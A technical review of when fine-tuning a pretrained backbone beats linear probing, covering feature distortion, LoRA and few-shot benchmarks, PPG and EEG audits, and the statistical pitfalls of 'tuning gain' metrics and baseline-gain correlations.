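Linear probing beat full-model tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. Full-model tuning did better on the other two, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had imitated the original dataset.

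Most of linear probing's average lead of 6.9 points comes from three datasets, DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it led by 18 to 24 points. Over the other seven, it led by only 1.2 points on average. DomainNet had the largest gap and was unusual because full-model tuning also did worse there on data like the training data, scoring 84.5% against linear probing's 89.4%. The researchers suggest that DomainNet's training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small.

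Other checks support parts of the theory. Even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen using the shifted test data, full-model tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. With an older pretrained model that had worse features, full-model tuning did better than linear probing on shifted data, 71% to 66%, which is consistent with the theory.

The direct evidence for uneven feature changes is weaker. On a dataset of animal photographs, tuning a real network moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. This difference is small, whereas in the linear network features outside the span of the training data don't move at all. It is therefore unclear how much of the accuracy gap uneven feature changes explain.

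### Training the head first

If the head starts close to the right weights, φ in the bound is small and the backbone receives little misleading correction. Head-first tuning therefore trains a linear probe, uses it as the starting head, and only then updates all the weights. It takes about as much compute as ordinary tuning, because training the probe requires little. On the animal dataset, it changed the features 17 to 19 times less than ordinary tuning did.

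Kumar and colleagues prove that head-first tuning avoids distortion only when the pretrained features are already perfect, in which case there is no reason to tune the backbone. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies the more useful case in which the backbone lacks a feature the task needs.

In their setting, the true value is a sum of m + 1 terms of the form max(0, w · x), each with its own direction w. The pretrained network already contains m of these directions exactly. It also has one spare unit with very small weights pointing in a random direction. Tuning has to turn the spare unit towards the missing direction without disturbing the others.

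Training the head first delays this distortion but does not prevent it. While one feature is missing, the best available head gives the known features the wrong weights to compensate. Full-model tuning then corrects these weights, but shifts the known features in the process.

Boursier and Flammarion instead let the head learn much faster than the backbone, so that the head always fits the current features. In this kind of network, a unit then turns at a speed inversely proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. A spare unit whose weight vector is one hundredth as long as the others' turns 10,000 times as fast, so it can turn to the missing direction while the known features barely move. If the directions are perpendicular and the input has enough dimensions, the number of examples needed grows with the input's dimension d but not with m. Learning everything from scratch needs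 at least on the order of m × d examples.

One experiment compared tuning methods using 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. Ordinary and head-first tuning distorted the known features by similar amounts, and ordinary tuning generalised worst of all the methods that updated the backbone. Training the head quickly and the backbone slowly did much better, as did L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance between the backbone's current and pretrained weights. Both took more passes over the data to reach their best results.

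This result conflicts somewhat with the earlier experiments by Kumar and colleagues, in which head-first tuning beat both of these alternatives on the animal photographs. The stopping point may explain the difference. In the simulation, head-first tuning did well at first and deteriorated later, while Kumar and colleagues kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Head-first tuning with early stopping therefore remains a sensible default, but training the head first does not protect against training for too long.

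Separate learning rates also work well on real models. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced FewTrans, a benchmark of image classification tasks with very few labels, in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They searched for the best settings for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with one labelled image per class, and found that the best learning rate for the head was 50 to 5,000 times the backbone's, depending on the dataset.

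### What changes inside real networks

Luo and colleagues found that tuning all of a vision transformer's weights on a few dozen images did not lead to severe overfitting, even though the model has tens of millions of weights. To find out why, they measured how far the weights moved. In each of the network's 12 blocks, full-model tuning changed the weights by a total distance of only 0.01 to 0.07, while LoRA's added matrices produced changes of 0.4 to 1.0. With both methods, the later blocks changed most.

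Full-model tuning changed the features in the last few layers more than LoRA did, even though it changed the weights much less. The team compared the features before and after tuning using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs. Many small weight changes across a network can add up to a large change in its output, so the size of the weight changes is a poor guide to how much the features have changed.

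The researchers suggest that small changes prevent overfitting by keeping the network in a flat region of the loss, where slightly different weights work almost equally well. This is plausible, but they did not measure flatness. They also did not test the tuned models on shifted inputs, so their results don't show whether these small changes cause the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described.

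In *Are Earth Observation Foundation Models Really Foundation Models?* (2026), Turkoglu and Aasen look at which parts of the weights change during tuning. A singular value decomposition ranks the input directions of a weight matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Turkoglu and Aasen call a model spectrally stable if tuning preserves the strongest directions. DINOv2 and the language model BERT were stable, and tuning mostly rotated a small set of directions. In Earth-observation models such as AnySat and Presto, tuning rewrote many of the strongest directions.

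Turkoglu and Aasen argue that this instability explains why pretraining often fails to speed up learning in Earth-observation models, and why LoRA sometimes collapses on them. In a test of crop classification across regions, the pretrained models did only slightly or inconsistently better than the same models trained from random weights. This is good evidence that the pretraining did not help much, but it is less certain that instability was the cause, because a task very different from pretraining could produce both large weight changes and small benefits. Stability alone isn't a sign of quality, since a learning rate close to zero would make any model look stable.

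### Updating only part of the network

LoRA is a parameter-efficient tuning method, which means it adapts the backbone by training only a small number of weights. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + AC, where A and C are thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 trains 12,288 weights, about 2% of the 589,824 that full-model tuning trains.

FewTrans compares these methods on ten image datasets, with 600 tasks sampled from each. A task has 2 to 15 classes and at most 10 training images per class. The table shows average accuracy with CLIP's image encoder as the backbone.

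| Method | What it trains besides the head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Nothing | 77.2% |
| Full-model tuning | All weights | 81.0% |
| LoRA | Thin matrices added to existing ones | 81.2% |
| BitFit | Only the constants added in each layer | 81.2% |
| Adapter | Small extra layers | 81.4% |
| VPT | Extra learned inputs | 82.1% |
| TSA | Small adapters specific to each task | 82.3% |

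Every method of adapting the backbone improved accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, and the methods differed by at most 1.3 points. The choice of pretrained model mattered much more. When every model was fully tuned, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% for a ResNet-50 to 85.3% for the larger of two DINOv2 models.

Every parameter-efficient method is slightly ahead of full-model tuning in Luo and colleagues' table, although their discussion describes full-model tuning as consistently better. In a separate comparison on 6,000 matched tasks, LoRA led full-model tuning by 0.85 points. The difference was statistically significant on four of the ten datasets, all in LoRA's favor. LoRA also took 5.5 hours instead of 13.3 and used 7.1 gigabytes of memory instead of 12.1. These results suggest that full-model tuning works surprisingly well with few labels, but has no accuracy advantage to justify the extra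 time and memory.

The gain from full-model tuning over linear probing varied widely between datasets. It was 8.4 points on plant diseases, 8.1 on quick drawings and 6.1 on satellite images, but only 0.4 on flowers. The gain was not always large when images looked unlike ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists entirely of sketches, it was only 1.0 point.

A test with both halves of CLIP fits the idea that a good starting head protects the features. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name, so the text half acts as a ready-made head. The team tuned both halves on some of a dataset's classes and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose from 69.3% without tuning to 71.3%. Six methods designed for models like CLIP, most of them based on learning prompts, scored below the untuned model. These tests changed the classes but not the style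 of the images, so they don't contradict the losses on shifted data. They show that tuning every weight doesn't always damage what a model can do outside its training task.

### Useful weights without useful features

A model might be worth tuning even when its frozen features are useless, if tuning can change those features. MOMENT's frozen features were no better for pulse signals than an untrained network's, so Kataria and colleagues tested whether MOMENT's weights could still help as a starting point for further training.

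The team pretrained the same architecture on PPG twice, once from random weights and once from the general-purpose MOMENT weights (continued pretraining). Both networks learned to fill in hidden stretches of 9.6 million 30-second recordings, without health labels. The team saved a copy of each network every 2,000 training steps, froze it, and fitted linear probes for the health tasks. They repeated the experiment three times with the 40-million-weight MOMENT, and ran it once with the 120-million-weight Chronos-2, using Chronos-2's own forecasting task.

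The table shows the median improvement from continued pretraining over pretraining from random weights, across the 15 regression tasks in the random-weights control.

| Starting model | Before PPG training | After 2,000 steps | Advantage faded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT | +1.3% | +4.6% | About 12 million recordings |
| Chronos-2 | +9.9% | +7.9% | About 3 million recordings |

The recording counts in the last column include repeats, because training passes over the data several times. Both advantages had faded after roughly 6,000 steps. The two counts differ so much because MOMENT processed 2,048 recordings per step and Chronos-2 only 512.

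MOMENT provides the clearer evidence. Its two versions started almost level and had identical training settings, and a gap opened once PPG training began. The general-purpose weights therefore made learning faster without already containing useful features. Chronos-2 started with an advantage of 9.9%, which then shrank, so its 7.9% may largely reflect features it already had. Its run from random weights also used a peak learning rate ten times as high as its run from pretrained weights, which diverged at the higher rate.

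By the end of training, the two Chronos-2 versions performed equally well, and MOMENT kept an R² advantage of only 0.007. MOMENT's learning-rate schedule covered 400,000 steps, but the team stopped training after 26,000, when the rate was still about 99% of its peak. A full run might have ended differently, although an advantage that has nearly disappeared seems unlikely to return.

The researchers could also predict which tasks would benefit most early in tuning. Across all 45 regression tasks, the original model's R² had a rank correlation with the early benefit of 0.60 for MOMENT and 0.65 for Chronos-2. But for MOMENT, the R² of a network with random weights predicted the benefit just as well. The score probably identifies tasks that are easy to learn from a pulse signal, regardless of what the network has already learned.

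Continued pretraining updates the whole backbone, as full-model tuning does, but it learns from unlabelled signals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much MOMENT's weights help when tuned on a few hundred labelled recordings. It does show that poor frozen features aren't enough reason to reject a model that will be trained further, especially when data or computing power is limited.

### When the recipe produces the gain

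Some reported gains come from comparisons that treat the tuned model and the frozen baseline differently. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, give an example from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They audited a method by Dani and Liebe that trains only the last block of a pretrained model on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset and then fits a linear probe. This is a much smaller update than full-model tuning, but it is also evaluated against a frozen pretrained model.

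Dani and Liebe reported that adaptation raised seizure-detection scores from 46.9 to 83.1 for the model BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for CBraMod. The scores are ROC-AUC, the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random seizure recording above a random normal one, so 50 is chance.

Johny and Sankoorikal found two problems in the released code. By default, it loaded the pretrained weights for the frozen baseline but started adaptation from random weights. For CBraMod, the probe also read the output of a layer meant for reconstructing the signal, and it did so with dropout switched on, which randomly removes part of the network's activity. With pretrained weights in both conditions and probes on the backbone's normal output, the results were:

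| Model | Frozen | Last block adapted | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 55.0 | 54.4 | −0.6 (−3.8 to +2.6) |
| CBraMod | 92.00 | 92.02 | +0.01 (−0.02 to +0.04) |

CBraMod's large gain came from a broken baseline. With a corrected probe, the frozen features score 92, well above the published score after adaptation. The auditors chose this probe after seeing earlier results. They also couldn't reproduce the whole original table with any configuration they ran, so they can't be certain how the published numbers arose. But both of the baseline's problems are visible in the code, and fixing them removed the gains.

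On the same test data, a frozen BIOT with random weights beat the pretrained one by 35.8 points. The test set contained only two patients, and the advantage disappeared when the auditors rotated patients between the training and test sets. Full-model tuning of BIOT with labels scored 87.5 on the original two patients, compared with 55.0, but this split can't establish a large improvement because an untrained network also scored very well on it.

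The measured gain also depended on how the probes were trained. With a fixed recipe of 10 passes over the data, adapting BIOT's last block seemed to add between 1.9 and 9.2 points in some tests on rotated patients. Most of the differences shrank when the auditors used the same larger search for the frozen and adapted models, with 30 settings and up to 500 passes. After correcting for overlap between the training sets, the auditors found no gain whose 95% interval excluded zero.

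### Choosing settings without extra labels

A wide search can create a new problem, because choosing the best settings requires labelled data. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier studies that trained on a handful of labelled images but chose settings with a large labelled validation set, since anyone who had those extra labels would train on them.

The choice of settings matters because the best ones vary widely, even between similar tasks. For ten tasks from the same satellite dataset, with one training image per class, the best backbone learning rate ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 and the best number of passes through the training data from 15 to 40. On a single task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to over 60% depending on the settings. Cross-validation is impossible with one image per class, because there is nothing to hold out. With five images per class, holding one out leaves four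 for training, so the settings are chosen for four images per class rather than five.

FewTrans therefore doesn't choose. The team finds a reasonable centre for the settings on a separate dataset, builds a grid around it, and tunes one model at each point. It then averages their scores for each class:

S(x) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ(x) is the output of the i-th tuned model and N is the number of models. On the satellite dataset, nine individual combinations of learning rates scored between 42.5% and 71.0%. Their mean was 60.0%, but the ensemble scored 70.2%, close to the best single model.

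This is a fair way to compare methods when nobody can tune them properly, and it lowers the score of methods that work only with perfect settings. However, the penalty is inconsistent, since the correlation between a method's sensitivity and the accuracy it lost was only 0.38. Averaging can also raise accuracy. On aircraft images, the ensemble scored 63.4%, while the best of its nine members scored 61.9%. The result therefore overstates what a user would get from a single tuned model.

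One part of the paper gives every method a grid of nine settings, but the implementation details describe grids of 27 for image-only methods with two learning rates and 15 for methods with one. If the larger grids were used, some methods had more models to average than others, which may have made the comparison unfair.

The number of labels also affects the comparison. Earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing could beat full-model tuning when there were very few examples, but that full-model tuning won on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. In FewTrans, full-model tuning won on all ten datasets with at most 10 examples per class. The two studies used different models, and FewTrans also gave the backbone its own low learning rate, so tuning doesn't become worthwhile at the same number of labels in every case.

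### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between frozen and fully tuned models should match the following conditions:

- **Starting point.** Both methods need the same pretrained weights, input processing and output layer. Before any training, they should produce identical features for the same input, which is easy to check.
- **Search effort.** Each method needs a similar number of trials over a range that suits it. Giving both the same learning rate is not a fair substitute, because a good rate for a head can be thousands of times too high for a backbone.
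- **Training length.** Both methods should train until validation performance stops improving. A fixed number of passes can leave a linear probe unfinished or push full-model tuning into overfitting.
- **Labels.** Labels used to choose settings count towards the total. If the number of labels is likely to vary in practice, the comparison should cover several amounts.
- **Test sample.** Both methods should face the same tasks and patients, with enough of them to measure variation. With one training image per class, DINOv2's accuracy on satellite images could fall below 50% or exceed 80% depending on which images the researchers happened to draw.

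Even a matched comparison can give a misleading tuning gain if the head on the frozen model fails to train. On the smartphone dataset where this happened with MOMENT, Kataria and colleagues report that tuning cut the systolic error from over 40 mmHg to 16.6 mmHg at best. A linear regression on age, height and weight, without the pulse signal, had an error of 7.3 mmHg.

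## Tuning gain: its definitions and its arithmetic

The size of the tuning gain depends on the formula used to calculate it, even when the frozen and tuned scores are both sound. Let H be a model's score under head-only tuning and F its score under full-model tuning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table applies five formulas to three improvements of five percentage points each.

| Measure | Formula | 10% to 15% | 50% to 55% | 90% to 95% |
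|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | F − H | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Relative gain | (F − H) / H | 50% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Share of remaining error removed | (F − H) / (1 − H) | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
| Log ratio | ln(F / H) | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Recovery | H / F | 67% | 91% | 95% |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of only 5.6%, but it halves the error. On 1,000 recordings, correct answers rise from 900 to 950 and mistakes fall from 100 to 50. For a clinic that has to follow up every mistake, the drop in error is the more useful measure. Raising accuracy from 10% to 15% increases correct answers by 50%, but 94% of the mistakes remain.

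### What each formula assumes

The difference is the easiest measure to interpret, and it behaves the same way at both ends of the scale. But it can't be used to combine results in different units, such as blood pressure in mmHg and heart rate in beats per minute.

Relative gain solves the problem of units, but it is calculated from a baseline score of zero. On the activity task, where guessing among three activities gives 33%, tuning raised the smallest MOMENT model from 77.0% to 87.0%. That is a relative gain of 12.9% measured from zero, or 22.8% measured from the guessing level.

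Relative gain also treats rises and falls unequally. If one model goes from 50% to 100% and another from 100% to 50%, their relative gains are +100% and −50%. The average gain is +25%, although the models' average score has not changed. The log ratio gives +0.693 and −0.693, which cancel out. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980) show in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* that the log ratio is the only measure of relative change that is symmetric in this way, adds up over successive changes, and matches the ordinary percentage when changes are small.

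These properties don't determine whether to compare scores or errors. For the improvement from 90% to 95%, the log ratio of the scores is 0.054, while the log ratio of the errors, ln(0.10 / 0.05), is 0.693.

Education researchers have long measured improvement as the share of remaining error removed, which they call normalised gain. Hake, in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, gives the example of a class whose average test score rises from 44% to 63%. The class gained 19 points out of a possible 56, so its normalised gain is 34%. The formula works poorly when the starting score is near perfect. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) points out that normalised gain can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit, and that it is undefined for a student who starts with full marks.

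Datta and colleagues evaluated DNA models by recovery, which equals 1 / (1 + relative gain). They report that frozen features recover an average of 95% to 100% of tuned performance on promoter tasks, depending on the model, and 60% to 88% on splice-site tasks. A high recovery can accompany a useful gain. DNABERT-2's promoter score rose from 94.8 when frozen to 97.2 with LoRA, which is a recovery of 97.5%, yet LoRA closed 46% of the gap between the frozen score and a perfect score.

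Recovery can also be high when a model has no skill. On Simband, always answering "AF" gives an F1 of about 58%, which is 83% of the best tuned model's 69.7%.

A recovery above 100% means that the frozen model scored higher than the tuned one. Datta and colleagues report 124% for Nucleotide Transformer on one enhancer task. This may be a copying error, because the frozen score and its uncertainty are identical to those in the row above, which is for a different enhancer task. Many of their tuned scores also come from other publications, so recovery reflects differences between training recipes as well as the effect of tuning.

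### One name for two formulas

The PPG benchmark calls two different calculations tuning gain. For classification, Kataria and colleagues divide the improvement by the frozen score:

gain = (F − H) / H

For regression, they divide by the frozen error:

gain = (MAE_head − MAE_full) / MAE_head

Since a perfect MAE is zero, the regression formula gives the share of the remaining error that tuning removes. A classifier that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy has a gain of 5.6% by the classification formula. The same improvement, expressed as a fall in error rate from 10% to 5%, is a gain of 50% by the regression formula.

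The two gains also have different upper limits, which are 100% for regression and (1 − H) / H for classification, where H is the model's frozen accuracy. On identifying people from their pulse, Chronos-2 (120 million weights) has a frozen accuracy of 30.6%, so its gain could be as high as 227%, while MOMENT (125 million weights) has a frozen accuracy of 89.7% and could gain at most 11.5%.

Chronos-2's published tuning gains are 36.57 for classification, given as a percentage, and 0.04 for regression, given as a fraction (4%). They are not evidence that tuning helps Chronos-2 nine times as much with classification as with regression.

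### One task behind Chronos-2's lead

Applying the classification formula to the published task scores reproduces the family averages, including 36.57% for Chronos-2 and 11.17% for MOMENT. The other figures in the next table are calculated from the same scores but do not appear in the benchmark. Each cell gives the average over all six tasks, followed in brackets by the average without the identification task. The log ratios are averaged and then converted back to percentages.

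| Family | Difference, in points | Relative gain | Log ratio, as a percentage | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 14.1 (6.2) | 36.6% (10.3%) | 27.0% (9.5%) | 24.9% (14.2%) |
| MOMENT | 7.3 (7.2) | 11.2% (11.5%) | 10.2% (10.4%) | 25.6% (21.1%) |
| GPT-PPG | 6.8 (6.2) | 11.5% (10.0%) | 10.8% (9.4%) | 19.6% (17.3%) |
| MOMENT-PPG | 1.0 (4.1) | 2.2% (5.9%) | 1.2% (5.3%) | −5.7% (14.0%) |

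Chronos-2's large gain comes mostly from identification. Tuning raised the accuracy of its smaller model from 33.49% to 83.28% and that of its larger model from 30.61% to 87.98%, which are relative gains of 149% and 187%. These two results account for 28 of the 36.57 points. Without them, Chronos-2 gains 10.3%, less than MOMENT's 11.5%.

Log ratios reduce the influence of the two large values but keep Chronos-2 well ahead, at 27% to 10%. MOMENT is slightly ahead by the share of shortfall removed, even with identification included. Without that task, MOMENT leads by all four measures, though only slightly by the other three.

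The identification result is still worth keeping, because an improvement of 50 to 57 points is large and would matter to anyone building an identification system. But readers can infer little from it about how tuning would affect Chronos-2 on another task. On activity recognition, tuning lowered the accuracy of both Chronos-2 models, by 5.4 and 3.0 points. Readers would learn more from seeing identification reported separately than from any average that includes it.

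MOMENT-PPG shows the opposite weakness. Its average change is positive by three measures and negative by the fourth, again because of identification. Tuning cut its smallest model's identification accuracy from 85.7% to 58.7%, a relative loss of 32%. But the error nearly tripled, so the share of shortfall removed is −189%. This measure gives great weight to losses from a high starting score, whereas relative gain gives great weight to improvements from a low one.

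GPT-PPG's gain depends heavily on its largest model, which has 345 million weights. Two of that model's results account for 4.6 of the family's 11.5 points. Its F1 for AF detection on the Stanford data rose from 62.8% to 87.3%, and its identification accuracy rose from 44.0% to 63.3%. The model's frozen scores on both tasks are far below those of the two smaller GPT-PPG models, and Kataria and colleagues suspect that training of the backbone or the head was unstable. If the head was at fault, part of the gain only makes up for a bad baseline.

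A single task can also affect the average gain in regression, even with 45 evaluations. MOMENT's average regression gain is about 5%. If tuning had reduced the systolic error on the smartphone data to 16.6 mmHg, the best tuned result, for all three model sizes, that one evaluation would account for about 1.4 of the 5 percentage points.

### Why low frozen scores go with large gains

Chronos-2 has the lowest feature quality for classification and the largest relative gain. The gain is calculated by subtracting H, so low values of H tend to go with large gains even when tuning is not the cause. The Chronos-2 result therefore does not by itself show that models with weak frozen features respond best to tuning.

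Suppose H and F are independent across models and have the same variance, s². The covariance between H and F − H is then −s², and the variance of F − H is 2s². The correlation is

−s² / (s × √2 s) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) give the same result for medical measurements. They attribute it to mathematical coupling, which means that one variable is part of the other.

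Frozen and tuned scores are rarely independent. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, set out the general formula in a study of recovery after stroke. If r is the correlation between H and F, and q is the standard deviation of F divided by that of H, then

correlation of H with F − H = (qr − 1) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

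When the two spreads are equal, q = 1 and the formula reduces to −√((1 − r) / 2). The correlation is then −0.50 for r = 0.5 and −0.22 for r = 0.9, so zero is the wrong baseline for an observed correlation.

Random error strengthens the effect. If an unlucky test sample or a poor training run lowers H, it raises the gain by the same amount. Medical researchers face the same problem with blood pressure. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* warns against concluding from such a correlation that a treatment works better for patients whose blood pressure starts high.

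Dividing by H doesn't remove the coupling. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) studied the formula (x − y) / x, where x is the value before treatment and y the value after. The regression tuning gain has the same form. If x and y are uncorrelated and have the same mean and standard deviation, the expected correlation between x and the percentage reduction is 0.71.

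A test against zero can mislead, as one of Tu's examples shows. In 47 sites of gum disease, pocket depth before surgery had a correlation of 0.354 with the percentage reduction in depth afterwards. A test against zero suggests that surgery helped deeper pockets more (p = 0.015). But depths before and after surgery had a correlation of 0.207, and given that, coupling alone would produce a correlation of 0.63 between initial depth and percentage reduction. The observed correlation is significantly lower (p = 0.014), so deeper pockets had a smaller percentage reduction than shallow ones.

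### Separating a real pattern from the coupling

Statisticians have proposed several remedies. Oldham's method correlates F − H with the average of H and F instead of H. This correlation is zero whenever H and F have equal spread, so it shows whether tuning has brought the models' scores closer together or moved them further apart. Tu's version for percentage changes compares the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) before and after tuning. The two values should be equal if the percentage gain doesn't depend on the starting score.

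Two tasks from the PPG benchmark show the difference these methods can make. The table uses the scores of all 11 configurations, and the calculations are again new. The coupling-only column gives the correlation the formula predicts if tuning leaves the spread unchanged.

| | AF, Stanford | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of frozen scores | 9.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard deviation of tuned scores | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
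| Correlation of frozen score with F − H | −0.96 | −0.49 |
| Correlation from coupling alone | −0.51 | −0.55 |
| Oldham's correlation | −0.89 | +0.11 |

On both tasks, models with lower frozen scores appear to gain more. For mental workload, coupling alone accounts for the whole pattern. For AF detection, the pattern is real, because tuning brought models that started between 55% and 86% to within 9 points of one another. Consistent with this, the coefficient of variation falls from 0.14 to 0.03 for AF detection and hardly changes for mental workload.

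Even if models with weaker frozen features really do gain more from tuning, that doesn't mean weak features make a model easier to tune. When nearly all the tuned models end up at the same level, each model's gain is just how far below that level it started. The labels may be good enough for any of these backbones to learn the task, or the task may have a ceiling that they all reach. Goldsmith and colleagues note that Oldham's method can't distinguish a ceiling from other causes of a smaller spread.

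Measuring gain as the share of the starting error that tuning removes doesn't help here either. If every tuned model scored 87%, one that started at 55% would have removed 71% of its error and one that started at 85% only 13%. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) found the same problem in a study of physics teaching. Final scores did not depend on starting scores, so calculating normalised gain introduced a dependence on them.

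Chiolero and colleagues simulated the growth of 500 children, with a known correlation between initial body mass index and its later change. The simple correlation was always too low. Oldham's method was also wrong in most scenarios, because it relates the change to the midpoint between the two values rather than to the starting value. Large individual differences in growth could widen the spread of values even when starting values had no effect.

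Blomqvist's method gave the right answer on average in these simulations. It corrects the slope b from a regression of change on starting value:

corrected slope = (b + k) / (1 − k)

where k is the share of the variance in starting values that comes from measurement error. If the estimate of k is wrong, so is the correction.

Estimated from the reported standard errors, k is about 2% for AF detection, where the slope stays at −0.87, and about 31% for mental workload, where the slope shrinks from −0.57 to −0.37. The true slope for mental workload could easily be zero, although the corrected value, unlike Oldham's result, still looks like a trend. With 11 configurations, the uncorrected slope already has a standard error of about 0.3, and the correction increases that error. The configurations also come from only four families, so they are less informative than 11 unrelated models would be.

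A simpler precaution is to measure H twice, with different random seeds and different test recordings, and use one measurement to rank the models by starting score and the other to calculate the gain. An unlucky result in the first measurement no longer raises the gain. According to Chiolero and colleagues, this approach tends to underestimate real relationships, because the score used for ranking still contains error.

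### A larger gain is not a better model

A large gain can come from a high tuned score or a low frozen one, but only a high tuned score benefits someone who plans to use the tuned model. The regression results show why the two causes should be separated. Kataria and colleagues publish one average normalised error (lower is better) for both tuning strategies combined and another for frozen backbones alone, so the average for tuned models is twice the combined figure minus the frozen one.

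| Family | Tuning gain | Frozen error | Tuned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-PPG | 11% | 0.28 | −0.24 |
| MOMENT | 5% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 4% | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| MOMENT-PPG | 2% | −0.22 | −0.14 |

GPT-PPG starts with poor frozen results and has by far the largest gain, but Chronos-2 has the lowest error after tuning. Kataria and colleagues say that GPT-PPG also trails MOMENT-PPG. This is true of their overall average, which includes the frozen results. Among tuned models alone, GPT-PPG is ahead of MOMENT-PPG and close behind Chronos-2.

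MOMENT-PPG has a gain of 2%, yet its normalised error worsens from −0.22 to −0.14. The two measures can disagree because the gain averages percentage changes, so a few large improvements can outweigh many small losses. The normalised error divides each task's changes by the spread of results on that task, so a small percentage loss counts heavily if all the models perform similarly. For the same reason, MOMENT's normalised error falls by 0.48, almost as much as GPT-PPG's 0.52, although MOMENT's percentage gain is less than half as large.

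A small gain is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the frozen features were already good, that the signal contains little information about the target, or that tuning improved performance on some tasks and hurt it on others.

The rule for choosing the final model also affects the gain. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) tuned three models for spreadsheet-like data on 51 datasets and measured the error reduction relative to the same frozen model. They kept the original weights if no tuned version did better on validation data. This is sensible in practice, but it means that most harmful tuning runs are counted as a gain of zero. If MOMENT-PPG used such a rule and it always chose correctly, the average classification gain would rise from 2.2% to 6.6% with no change to the tuning itself.

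Ning and colleagues also found that the larger improvements were concentrated in some of the datasets. Their method DiagScale adjusts how strongly the model compares different parts of its input, and it trains at most 0.03% of the weights. Its overall improvement was close to that of full-model tuning on all three models, and the two methods tended to help on the same datasets, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.89. A high tuning gain therefore shows that adapting the model helped, but not that every weight had to change.

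### Gains over a different reference model

Some studies report a gain that looks like tuning gain but has a different baseline. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, define relative performance gain as

(P_tuned − P_reference) / P_reference × 100%

where P is the score on a task. The reference is either the same architecture with untrained random weights or a specialist model built for that task, such as a U-Net for outlining tumours. Neither is the pretrained model with a newly trained head, so the figure also includes the effect of pretraining.

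The team compared two foundation models for prostate MRI. ProFound learned from about 5,000 scans by filling in hidden parts of the image. ProViCNet learned from 4,401 patients by contrasting image patches, guided by biopsy-confirmed lesions. The five test tasks were grading suspected cancer, outlining lesions, sharpening images, correcting distortions, and generating one type of scan from another.

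Huang and colleagues suggest that a model gains most on tasks that resemble its pretraining. They measured resemblance by the distance between a model's features before and after tuning, which is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. For both models, gains over the specialist were larger when this distance was smaller, with correlations stronger than −0.8. ProFound gained 20.7% on correcting distortions and 15.9% on sharpening images, both of which resemble filling in missing parts. On cancer grading, it scored 0.634, compared with 0.620 for the same architecture trained from scratch.

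Pretraining also saved computing time. Tuning ProFound took 31% to 72% of the GPU-hours needed to train the same architecture from scratch, and tuning ProViCNet took 39% to 54%.

The idea is plausible, but the paper's numbers support it only weakly. The paper reports gains for ProFound of 21.23% on grading and 8.99% on outlining lesions, and calls them limited, although 21.23% is higher than ProFound's gain on correcting distortions. The same two figures also appear as ProViCNet's largest gains, so at least one pair is probably wrong. Each correlation is calculated from only five tasks, so a single wrong value could change it substantially. The specialist also differs from task to task, so a large gain may only mean that the specialist was weak.

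The distances also conflict with the methods section, which says that ProFound's backbone stayed frozen during what the paper calls fine-tuning and that only the decoder or head was trained. Every distance should then be zero, yet the reported values go up to 0.80. Either the backbone did change, or the measured features came from somewhere else in the network. If the backbone did stay frozen, ProFound's gains come from head-only tuning and can't show what updating the backbone would add.

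## Whether frozen rankings predict tuned rankings

A team choosing among eleven pretrained models might test them all with frozen backbones and tune only the one that scores highest. This saves most of the computing time, but it works only if that model is also the best, or close to the best, after tuning.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. If there are n models without ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

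ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's correlation is 1 when the frozen and tuned rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's correlation has the same range but is based on how many pairs of models change order between the two rankings.

### Early results from image models

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) tested 17 ImageNet-pretrained models on 19 tasks. The tasks used ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite and medical pictures, and scenes, mostly computer-generated, in which the model had to count objects or judge distances. Kendall's rank correlation between the models' linear-probe and tuned scores was low on many datasets, particularly those outside ordinary photography. Zhai and colleagues concluded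 that linear probing was a poor substitute for tuning.

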